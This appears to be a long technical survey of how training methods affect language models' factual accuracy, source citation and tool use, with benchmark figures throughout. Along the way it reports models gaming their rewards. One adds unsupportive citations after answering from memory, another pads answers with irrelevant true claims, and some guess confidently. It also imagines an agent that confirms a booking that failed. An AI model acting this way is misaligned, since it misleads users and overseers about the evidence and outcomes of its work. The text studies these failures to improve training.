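A preference reward can add its own bias toward confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models tend to score answers higher when they express high confidence, regardless of quality. It compares SFT and ordinary PPO with two versions of PPO that correct this bias, using Llama 3 and Mistral models. The corrections can reduce calibration error without a large loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues' Qwen proxy had a similar bias. These results trace part of the problem to the reward, which developers can change.

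### How imitation can teach guessing

RLHF's supporters have also argued that it should make models more honest than SFT can. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the developers of PPO, made this argument in a 2023 talk. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) sets it out in more detail.

Suppose a contractor writes the correct answer to a question about an obscure person, and SFT trains a model to reproduce it. If the model already knows the answer, training teaches it to state what it knows. If it doesn't, training still teaches it to produce a specific name or date. The model may memorize that one answer, which does little good, or it may learn a general habit of giving specific answers when it doesn't know the facts.

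Contractors can't avoid this by writing "I don't know" for the hard questions, because they don't know which questions are hard for the model. If they write it for a question the model can answer, they teach the model to withhold knowledge. Goldberg points out that training on another model's answers causes both problems, since the two models know different things. Many current SFT datasets contain answers written by other models.

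In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. An invented answer will usually be wrong and get a low score, so the model should learn to rely on what it knows or decline to answer. But this requires scorers who can recognize invented answers, and hurried raters often can't. Goldberg's argument therefore supports reinforcement learning with well-informed scorers more than RLHF in general.

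Later research supports the part about SFT. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may have increased hallucination, meaning invented statements. These include *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2024) and *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), whose title states its main conclusion. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should train on answers the model wrote itself.

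Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. One is that SFT usually adjusts all of a model's parameters, so it might store the new fact, as pretraining does. The other is that InstructGPT's SFT version hallucinated less than the RLHF version. A third reader replied that the InstructGPT paper's results by model size show this difference only for the largest model, where it is small.

The InstructGPT figures don't test Goldberg's argument very directly, because they come from closed-domain requests, where the prompt supplies the facts. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. TruthfulQA is closer to that case. SFT made false answers less common there, contrary to what the argument would suggest, but mostly because the model gave uninformative replies instead. TruthfulQA's questions about popular myths are also a poor test of whether a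 model invents details about obscure subjects.

### When guessing pays

Whether a reward encourages guessing depends on how it treats three outcomes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an admission of ignorance earns a, and a wrong answer costs w. A model that has a chance p of being right should answer when

p − (1 − p) × w > a, which means p > (a + w) / (1 + w)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and admitting ignorance earns 0. If an error also earns 0, the break-even confidence is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. If an error loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 points raises this threshold to 75%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points sets the break-even confidence at t.

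Goldberg suggests a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for declining and a strongly negative one for errors. With rewards of 1, 0.2 and −1, for example, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being correct is above 60%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to the tests developers use to compare models. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of 40 harder ones. The table shows its expected score if it answers every question and if it declines the 40 harder ones.

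| Penalty for an error | Break-even confidence | Answers everything | Declines the hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65 | 57 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | −40 | 48 |

Ordinary grading ranks the guessing model higher, although 35% of its answers are wrong, compared with 5% for the model that declines. A developer who wants to rank high on such a test therefore has a reason to train a model to guess, whichever training algorithm they use.

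A very high penalty instead makes a model too reluctant to answer. At a penalty of 9, a model should decline any question on which it is less than 90% sure, even though many users would want an answer that is probably right. Reinforcement learning also can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it, so Goldberg suggests first using SFT to teach the model that reply.

It is common to recommend training facts with signals other than preferences, but the usual checkable reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so it always favours a guess when the model is unsure. Human raters could provide a better signal if they preferred an honest admission of ignorance to a convincing error.

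### Facts in models trained to reason

Models trained with checkable rewards for mathematics and coding often get more facts wrong. Chen and colleagues gave two such models and their non-reasoning counterparts questions from six test sets that call for long factual answers, to be answered without a search engine. A checker called VeriScore then split each answer into claims and searched Google for support.

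| | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |

These rates vary widely with the question. DeepSeek-V3's claims had support 75.0% of the time on a set of general questions about objects and concepts, 39.8% in biographies, and 22.3% on a set of especially difficult prompts. A web search may miss the evidence for a true claim, so the actual error rates are probably somewhat lower than the table implies. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and rates for late-2026 systems may be quite different.

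A language model judging overall quality still chose the reasoning models' answers more often. QwQ won 68% of comparisons with Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek-R1 won 55% with DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models were less accurate, even though their training had concentrated on checkable problems.

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found a similar drop on shorter tests. DeepSeek-V3 gave true answers to 53.0% of TruthfulQA questions and DeepSeek-R1 to 45.2%. They then read 200 cases from another test where DeepSeek-V3 was right and DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, and found that most of DeepSeek-R1's errors came from a false step in its reasoning. A reward for the final answer doesn't penalize such steps directly.

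They also point out that training may fail to correct a confident error, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer learns nothing from its attempts, just as it learns nothing from mathematics problems it never solves. This explains why an error might persist, but not why a model would make an error that its predecessor didn't.

Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. In Li and Ng's results, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests, scoring 62.4% to GPT-4o's 59.0% on TruthfulQA. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that reasoning models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning generally answered short factual questions more accurately than their non-reasoning counterparts. Models trained with only one of the two methods mostly did worse than their counterparts.

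Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. Accuracy on short questions falls when a model declines to answer as well as when it invents an answer, so a lower score doesn't always mean more hallucination. Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler cause for the losses they found: developers aimed the training at mathematics and code and gave little attention to facts.

### Preference pairs and rewards aimed at facts

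Developers can also train models for factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that Tian and colleagues (2023) and the FLAME project (2024) did this with DPO, using automatic fact-checking to build preference pairs in which the more accurate answer is preferred. These pairs record accuracy rather than taste, like the mathematics pairs that Pang and colleagues labelled by correctness.

Chen and colleagues tested this approach on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared it with reinforcement learning. They first had the model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, reasoning in writing before each answer. They then used SFT to train it on the answer with the highest share of supported claims. For DPO, they paired a more accurate answer with a less accurate one of similar length. Leaving out false claims makes an answer shorter, so without this matching the model might have learned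 only to write shorter answers.

For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward that has three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore finds support for. The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. For the third, a language model judges whether the answer is better overall than one by the original model. Chen and colleagues cut the checker's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds for training.

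The table shows averages over the six test sets. The win rate is against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge. The reinforcement learning run used only the accuracy and quality parts of the reward.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

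DPO raised the share of supported claims by 22.8 points but made the answers much less appealing to the judge. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy by about as much without that loss. However, its reward included overall quality and the DPO pairs didn't, so the difference doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than DPO for factual accuracy.

When the reward covered only accuracy, reinforcement learning produced answers in which 69.7% of claims were supported, but those answers won only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding the reward for detail, without the one for quality, raised the share of supported claims to 74.5% and lowered the win rate to 36.9%. The model had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question.

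In an early run, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A fact checker would score that answer highly, so discouraging such answers required a judgment of overall quality, which resembles a preference reward. Factual and preference rewards can each correct a fault in the other.

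This reward does little to teach a model to decline to answer. An answer that makes no claims has F = 0 and T = 0, so the first two parts of its reward are zero, as they would be if every claim in it were false. A single claim with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 on the accuracy part. By the break-even calculation, the model should guess whenever it has nothing better to offer, unless the quality judge rates an honest admission of ignorance higher.

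The results also all depend on automatic judges. Different versions of VeriScore supplied the training reward and the final measure of accuracy, and the study had no human validation. A model may have learned to make claims that are easy to find on Google as well as true ones.

Li and Ng's method, FSPO, rewards factual accuracy in a model's reasoning. A checker compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. FSPO adds the average score to the usual reward for a correct final answer. Training also reinforces supported sentences in unsuccessful attempts and discourages contradicted sentences in successful ones.

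After a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model was trained on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, its share of true answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on MATH 500 rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. On HaluEval, where the model has to pick the correct answer from two, its score rose from 48.0% to 83.0%.

Part of the HaluEval gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from better factual accuracy. One reasoning model in the same study scored 11.6%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because it failed to give its choice in the expected form. But FSPO also did better on this test than ordinary GRPO trained on the same questions, so the sentence-level checks seem to have helped.

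*Features as Rewards* (2026) replaces the outside checker with a reward based on interpretable patterns in a model's internal activity, and uses reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination. For comparison, the researchers also used SFT on examples of corrected and retracted claims. SFT also reduced hallucination, but by less than a third as much as reinforcement learning when the test covered both how often the model hallucinated and how it dealt with its errors. The SFT comparison was incomplete and used a single training run.

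A reward signal based on a model's internal patterns could make it easier to reward accuracy in long answers, since nobody would have to look up each claim. But the signal is only a proxy for accuracy, and it will help only as long as those patterns still distinguish true claims from false ones as training changes the model.

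## Grounding answers in sources

Grounding an answer means tying it to a source that the user supplied or the model found. A grounded answer keeps to any supplied text and names a source for each claim, so that a rater or user can check the claim. This gives developers an alternative to looking inside the model for signs of truth.

### Grounded answers and true answers

An answer can match its source and still be false. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model that searches the web and quotes what it finds. When the researchers asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They chose this example to show a failure, which they attribute to quoting unreliable sources.

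An answer can also be correct even though its citation doesn't support it. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, imagine a medical assistant that correctly recommends a heart drug but says that a trial found a 38% reduction in cardiovascular events, when the trial found 14%. A doctor who trusts the citation would choose a suitable drug but overestimate its benefit, and might monitor the patient less closely.

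A rater checking grounding needs only the claim and the passage, and decides whether the passage, if accurate, would establish the claim. Checking truth also requires deciding whether to believe the passage. Nakano and colleagues argue that grounding is much easier to judge and that raters agree on it more often, which makes the training signal less noisy.

### From a question to a citation

A system that answers from sources has to write a search query, fetch passages, select the useful ones, write an answer and cite the evidence, and each of these steps can fail differently.

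| Step | Possible failure | Training signal that could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Write a query | The query leaves out something the user said earlier | Relevance of the results, or success of the final answer |
| Fetch passages | The search engine returns outdated or unreliable pages | A reward for trying another query; otherwise the search engine itself needs work |
| Select evidence | The model picks a passage that shares words with the question but doesn't answer it | Labels showing which passages contain the evidence |
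| Write the answer | The model misstates the passages or ignores them and answers from memory | A check of each claim against the passages |
| Cite | The cited passage doesn't support the claim | Raters who can see the passage, or an automatic check of it |

A reward for the final answer can influence every step, but it doesn't show which step failed. The model also gets full credit when its search finds nothing useful but it already knows the answer.

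### Preference training with the evidence in view

Three systems built in 2021 and 2022 were trained on human preferences to ground their answers in sources. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 with a text-only web browser. At each step, it read a summary of the current page and issued a command, such as searching Bing, following a link or quoting a passage. It then wrote its answer from the quotations it had saved. It learned the commands through SFT on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. A reward model was trained on about 21,500 comparisons, in which raters saw each answer with its quotations.

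Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Imitating the demonstrators would not normally take a model past 50%, so using human comparisons of answers probably helped. Raters preferred this model, which used best-of-n sampling with 64 answers, to the SFT model 68% of the time. They preferred a version trained with reinforcement learning to the SFT model 58% of the time.

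These win rates measure overall quality, and support from sources is only one part of that. When Singhal and colleagues later trained a different model on WebGPT's preference data, nearly all the gain in reward came from longer answers.

GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, provides more direct evidence because its raters judged separately whether sources supported its answers. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) passed each question unchanged to Google Search and had the model write an answer followed by one quotation. The software allowed only word-for-word quotations from the retrieved pages, so the model couldn't invent one.

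Raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers, and the reward model was trained on about 33,000 such pairs. It received the same quotation as the raters, unlike the reading-task reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which never received the passage.

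The table shows the share of answers that raters judged both supported and plausible. The short factual questions come from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, and the requests for explanations come from a Reddit forum.

| | Short factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
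| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the preference stage, which added about 10 points on each set. With only 115 and 121 questions, each gain is close to the margin of error, but both are in the same direction. Using the reward model to choose among many answers helped more. On the short questions, the best result came close to the 83.5% for human-written answers with evidence selected by annotators.

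GopherCite could also decline to answer when the reward model gave its answer a low score. When it answered only the 70% of questions on which its answers scored highest, over 90% of its answers to short questions and over 80% of its explanations were supported and plausible. A score learned from preferences can therefore indicate when an answer lacks good evidence, at least on questions similar to those in its training data.

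### Conversations and the decision to search

Sparrow, a later DeepMind system, applied the same approach to conversations. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a user asks about the International Space Station and then types "What do they do up there?" Sparrow had to work out that "they" meant the astronauts before it could write a useful search query.

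The system also had to decide whether a reply needed a source. Raters compared four replies at a time, two with a web excerpt beside them and two without, so their choices indicated when evidence was useful. The finished system's decisions about when a source was needed matched the raters' about 90% of the time.

The table compares versions of the 70-billion-parameter model behind Sparrow. The last column is the product of the first two, which is roughly the share of factual questions that received a supported and plausible answer with evidence.

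| | Gave evidence when needed | Supported and plausible, when evidence given | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, one answer | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| SFT, one answer | 84% | 57% | 48% |
| SFT, best of eight | 91% | 76% | 69% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of eight (Sparrow) | 84% | 78% | 66% |

Most of the improvement came from using reward models trained on human judgments to choose among eight answers. Reinforcement learning added little further improvement in grounding. Human judgments also shaped the SFT model, which was trained on replies that raters had preferred.

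Glaese and colleagues then checked the truth of answers from 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a prompted model that couldn't search. They rated 63% of Sparrow's answers fully true, against 44% of the other model's. About 80% of Sparrow's answers were at least mostly true. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of search from that of training, and the researchers were rating their own system.

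All three systems support the conclusion that preference training can improve grounding when raters see the evidence, because they no longer need to know the answer themselves.

### What raters still miss

Raters who see the evidence can still be misled by a bad source or a literal reading of a good one. When Menick and colleagues asked GopherCite what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as supported, although they were instructed not to do so if they knew an answer was false.

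This question came from TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers there supported and plausible, but only 22.4% truthful. Both figures cover the same answers, so at least 36.9% were supported and plausible but not truthful.

The requirement to quote contributes to this. Few pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model has little to quote in support of a true answer. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only a small part of their brains, because it found an article debunking it. A short quotation can't support some other facts either. For example, to show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a model would have to list every president's occupations.

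WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, where 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. The two teams used different rating procedures, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But WebGPT's team had told its raters to look for trustworthy references, whereas GopherCite accepted whatever pages the search returned.

Sparrow had a similar weakness. It often found convincing web pages to support medical or financial advice that its rules prohibited, and sometimes to support stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues hadn't blocked forums or studied how reliable Sparrow's sources were.

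### Search trained on the final answer

More recent systems often learn to search without preferences or demonstrations. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a checkable reward, based on whether the model's final answer exactly matched the reference answer. The model reasons in writing and marks a query when it needs information. The software runs the search, inserts three Wikipedia passages into the text and lets the model continue. The model can search again before answering.

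Ordinary reinforcement learning would also adjust the probability of words in the inserted passages, even though the model didn't write them. Jin and colleagues left those words out of the update, which raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on seven question-answering tests from 34.3% to 43.1%.

A model of the same size scored 18.1% when it answered directly and 30.4% with passages from a single search and no further training. Reinforcement learning without search reached 27.6%. Search-R1 trained on questions from two of the seven tests, but its lead held on the other five, where it averaged 42.1%, compared with 29.6% for the model with a single search. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method that also uses no examples of the reasoning steps.

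A correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the model used its search results. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether the reasoning after each search drew properly on the results. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one document, 56.4% of these reasoning steps passed for Search-R1 and 58.6% for the best ReSearch model.

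On Natural Questions, two versions of Search-R1 answered 48.0% and 48.8% of questions correctly, but the judge approved 68.5% of the first version's reasoning steps and only 24.1% of the second's. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the second. When Zhou and colleagues added rewards for using the evidence, the approval rate rose by about 14% over a comparable Search-R1 model, and accuracy also improved.

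### More correct answers, worse citations

Training on final answers can also damage citations. Chen, Zhang and Cai trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer medical questions by searching guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical facts. They first fine-tuned it on a stronger model's well-supported answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning using one of two rewards. GPT-5.5 judged whether the model's citations supported its claims.

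| | SFT | Reward for correct answers | Correct answers count only if supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Claims with no citation or an unsupportive one | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |

Training with a reward only for correct answers raised accuracy by 5 points but nearly doubled the share of badly cited claims. Chen, Zhang and Cai conclude that the model learned to answer from memory and then add citations that looked relevant. The reward ignored citations, so it didn't penalize this. A checkable reward may therefore not be enough to make answers factually grounded, since one that checks only the answer can make the cited evidence less reliable.

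Their alternative reward withholds credit for a correct answer unless every claim passes a support test:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct and every claim passes, otherwise 0) + smaller terms for support, relevant searches and few searches

For each claim, an automatic checker estimates the probability that a cited passage implies it. Suppose three claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, and the threshold is 0.5. The model gets no credit for its answer because the third claim fails, even though the average score is 0.65. Without the term that rewards few searches, the model could gather many passages and cite them all for each claim to raise the chance that one passes.

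A more accurate model can give answers with weaker factual support. GPT-4o, using the same search tools as the grounded model, answered more questions correctly (84.3%), but GPT-5.5 rated its factual support slightly lower, at 4.25 out of 5 against the grounded model's 4.55.

### Whether rewarding faithfulness costs accuracy

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions that require combining several documents. They supplied the documents, including irrelevant ones, so the model didn't have to search. The model wrote a plan, listed the documents it would use, reasoned from them and gave an answer.

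Programs rewarded the correct format, the right choice of documents and an exact answer. A language model acting as judge added a reward if the reasoning followed the plan, stayed within the listed documents, matched their contents and led to the answer. In the table, "faithful" means the judge found the whole response consistent and supported, not that the written reasoning reveals how the model reached its answer.

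| | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: faithful | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 35.8% | 58.5% | 56.5% | 83.3% |
| SFT | 31.0% | 51.2% | 57.8% | 83.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, no judge | 51.5% | 82.0% | 62.5% | 94.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with judge | 53.1% | 83.9% | 64.1% | 96.3% |

Adding a judge to reward faithfulness improved both faithfulness and accuracy by a little under 2 points on average across all the 7-billion-parameter comparisons. Most of the total gain came from rewards that a program could compute, although one of these was already for choosing the right documents.

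In another version of the experiment, closer to training on answers alone, the model wrote only its reasoning and answer, and the reward covered only the answer and its format. Faithfulness rose from 76.5% to 81.7% on MuSiQue and fell from 93.7% to 93.0% on HotpotQA, a much smaller decline than Chen, Zhang and Cai saw.

The difference may come from the tasks. Liu and colleagues' model received documents that contained the evidence, so reading them was a good way to earn the reward. The medical model had to find its own evidence, and may have been able to answer many questions from memory. Rewarding only the answer probably harms grounding most when the model can do well without the sources.

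The same judge supplied part of the training reward and evaluated the results, which could exaggerate the benefit of including its reward. Two human annotators agreed with its individual checks 93% of the time on 500 MuSiQue responses. The experiment covered models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the smallest, with 0.5 billion, gained almost nothing from the full format.

The same test gives some idea of how commercial models handle supplied documents. On MuSiQue, the judge found 83.4% of GPT-5-mini's responses faithful, 77.6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 76.9% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. On HotpotQA, all three scored above 93%. So even when given the evidence, these models failed the check on roughly a fifth of MuSiQue's harder questions. The models date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

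### Citations and trust

People may trust a claim because it has a citation, even if the source doesn't support it. Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT's citations made its answers look more authoritative, and that people already tend to rely too much on automated systems. They also noted that their training rewards references that raters find convincing, so a model may learn to pick one-sided evidence. For example, it could quote a study accurately but leave out several that failed to replicate it.

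Raters called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of conversations, compared with 54% for the prompted model that couldn't search. But Sparrow's answers were also more often true, so the raters may have been responding to the accuracy of the answers, the presence of citations, or both. To separate these effects, researchers would need to show people the same answers with citations that support them and with citations that don't.

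Citations let readers check claims that would otherwise be hard to verify. They help most when checking is quick, so Menick and colleagues had GopherCite display the exact quotation. With only a link to a long page, readers would have to find the relevant passage themselves. A quotation can still mislead if the surrounding text changes its meaning.

Spot checks also become less informative as citations improve. Suppose bad citations are spread evenly and a reader checks three. The medical model rewarded only for correct answers had a bad citation rate of 31.8%, so the reader would have a 68% chance of finding at least one. The improved model's rate was 4.7%, which lowers that chance to 13%. Most readers of the improved model would find nothing wrong and might stop checking, although about one claim in 21 would still lack proper support.

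## Learning to use tools

A tool is any program a model can run by writing a call, which gives the program's name and its arguments (the values it needs). Software around the model runs the call, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. A search engine only returns text, so a model that writes a bad query can try again. Other tools change something outside the conversation, such as a flight reservation or a bank balance, and their effects can be hard to undo.

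### Five skills in one rebooking

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests models as customer service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. In one task, a passenger wants to change a basic economy flight. The airline's policy forbids this, but the agent can offer to cancel the reservation and book a new one.

The agent has to notice that it needs a tool, because it can't know from pretraining what this passenger has booked. It then has to choose the right tool. The obvious choice, the tool for changing flights, is wrong under the policy. The agent also has to write valid arguments. The booking tool's arguments include the number of bags the passenger must pay for, which depends on membership and cabin class, and the software doesn't check that number. Finally, the agent has to read the result. If the payment method isn't in the passenger's profile, the tool returns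 an error and doesn't make the booking. The agent then has to recover, perhaps by asking for another card, and stop once the new booking is in place.

### What a vote on the final reply misses

The agent might cancel the old flight, fail to book the new one, and still write a friendly message confirming the trip. A rater who sees only the messages will probably prefer that message to a blunt report that the passenger now has no flight. The simulated passenger in τ-bench can't see the agent's tool calls, and real customers usually can't either. Showing raters the calls would help, as showing quotations helped GopherCite's raters, but they would also need to know the airline's rules and check every argument in those calls.

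As with search, grading only the final result doesn't show which step failed. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time and any error ruins the task, about 40% of its runs fail, even though most steps in those runs are correct. Penalizing a failed run in training discourages the correct steps along with the mistake.

Reinforcement learning on the final outcome has the same problem. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) explains that, with only an outcome reward, GRPO gives every turn in a run the same advantage. Rewarding each step separately can also backfire. In the paper's example, a look-up earns a reward of 0.3, but a much larger outcome term outweighs it, so training discourages look-ups that the agent needs. The paper proposes identifying which kinds of step distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Look-ups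 don't distinguish them, so they get no reward of their own, and the training signal concentrates on the correct calls.

Preferences can also apply to single steps. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) applies them where two runs diverge. If two agents look up the same reservation, and one then asks for a card number while the other makes one up, a comparison at that point would cover only that decision. Ordinary RLHF's weakness in teaching tool use comes mostly from judging only the final reply.

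### Calls that a model labels for itself

An early method needed neither raters nor recorded sessions. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, gave GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, a few examples of calls to each of five tools, including a calculator, a calendar and a Wikipedia search. GPT-J inserted possible calls into ordinary web text and the software ran them. The researchers kept a call only if

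L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's loss on the next few tokens when it has the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its losses with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. In a sentence about the length of the Nile, asking a question-answering tool for the length reduced the loss by 2.08, which made the correct tokens about eight times as likely on average. In a sentence about 85 patients (23% of the total), GPT-J tried dividing 85 by 23. The result didn't help it predict the text, so the call failed the test.

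Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls. Its accuracy on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 7.5% to 40.4%, compared with 14.0% for the much larger GPT-3. With its tools switched off, the trained model scored 14.8%, so most of the improvement came from using the calculator.

This filter teaches a model when to call a tool and what input to give it, without using human preferences. It doesn't teach the model to chain tools, because the training text had no examples of one tool's output serving as another's input. The model also couldn't refine a poor search. The method was inefficient, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

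### Imitating recorded sessions

SFT on recorded sessions can cover longer tasks. The recordings contain user messages, tool calls and results, and the model learns to imitate the agent's part. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model trained this way is used, its own mistakes lead to situations that the recordings don't contain, and it may be unable to recover.

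Developers can add such situations to the recordings. In about 5% of the SFT sessions for *ToolRLA* (2026), a model names a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then picks a real one. The share of the model's calls that were to invented tools fell from about 8% after SFT to under 1% after reinforcement learning. The system also listed the valid tools in every prompt and checked tool names automatically, so it's unclear how much each measure contributed.

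### Rewards for the call and for the outcome

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, split recorded sessions into single steps and rewarded a model for matching the correct calls at each step. This avoids spreading one verdict over a whole session. Their reward is

reward = format + 6 × (match ÷ best possible match) − 3

The format score is 1 if the output has the required parts in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The match score gives points for the tool's name, its argument names and each argument's value. The total ranges from −3 to 4.

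Suppose the correct step is one call with three arguments. A perfect match scores 5 points: one for the tool's name, one for the argument names and three for the values. A correctly formatted call with one wrong value scores 4 points and earns a reward of 1 + 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 2.8. A correctly formatted call to the wrong tool, with no argument names in common, earns −2. An all-or-nothing reward would treat both calls as equally bad.

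Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples and tested the models on *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, which checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. The table shows percentage results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column shows how often the model correctly made no call when the available tools were irrelevant.

| Training | Overall | Multi-turn tasks | Irrelevant tools left alone |
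|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 4.3 | 62.7 |
| SFT | 36.5 | 0.8 | 72.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.7 | 0.4 | 52.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 58.4 | 18.1 | 76.7 |

SFT on the same number of examples made the model worse overall, while GRPO improved it on every measure. The difference depends on the starting model, however, as Llama 3.2 3B scored 44.2% after SFT and 44.1% after GRPO.

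In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a code interpreter for mathematics and used a simpler reward, which was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. During training, the interpreter ran the model's code and returned the result or the error message. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7% before training, 40.9% after SFT on solutions that included code, and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. The same model trained to reason in text alone reached 40.0% after more than twice as many steps of reinforcement learning. The model with the interpreter also learned to correct its code after an error, although the reward didn't depend on whether the code ran.

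A reward can distort a model's decision about whether to use a tool. According to *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for correct answers about images often skipped its tools and guessed. With a bonus for using them, it often gave its answer first and called the tools afterwards. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes how models that train only with tools available may overuse them, calling Python or a search engine even for elementary arithmetic. The paper's method penalizes calls on questions the model could have answered alone. *MATCH* (2026) lists other recent designs, including rewards that change in strictness during training and penalties for extra calls.

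Lu and colleagues train a model on short interactions in which it may need to ask the user a question or look something up before acting. A successful run earns

reward = 0.8^(k − 1) × α × c

Here k is the step at which the model makes the required call, and α is lower if it makes unnecessary calls. The last factor, c, is 1 if the model then correctly continues or stops, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a user forgets to give an order number. A model that asks for it and makes the call at the second step scores 0.8, or 0.4 if it also makes one unnecessary call. A model that invents the number scores 0.

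To assign credit within a run, Lu and colleagues also compare pairs of situations, such as one where the user has given a number and one where it is missing. A fixed copy of the original model estimates how likely each generated token is in each situation. Training reinforces tokens that are more likely in the current situation and discourages those that are more likely in the other. If the number is missing and the model writes one sentence saying so and another that treats the number as given, training can reward the first sentence and penalize the second.

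### Completing a task once and completing it every time

A program can check the result of a tool-use task even when the conversation varies. The reward in Sierra's τ-bench is 1 only if the final database is exactly right and the agent's messages contain all the required information. The company's successor benchmark, *τ³-Bench*, includes a banking test with 698 internal documents. It also checks the agent's changes to the database, such as freezing a card or opening a dispute.

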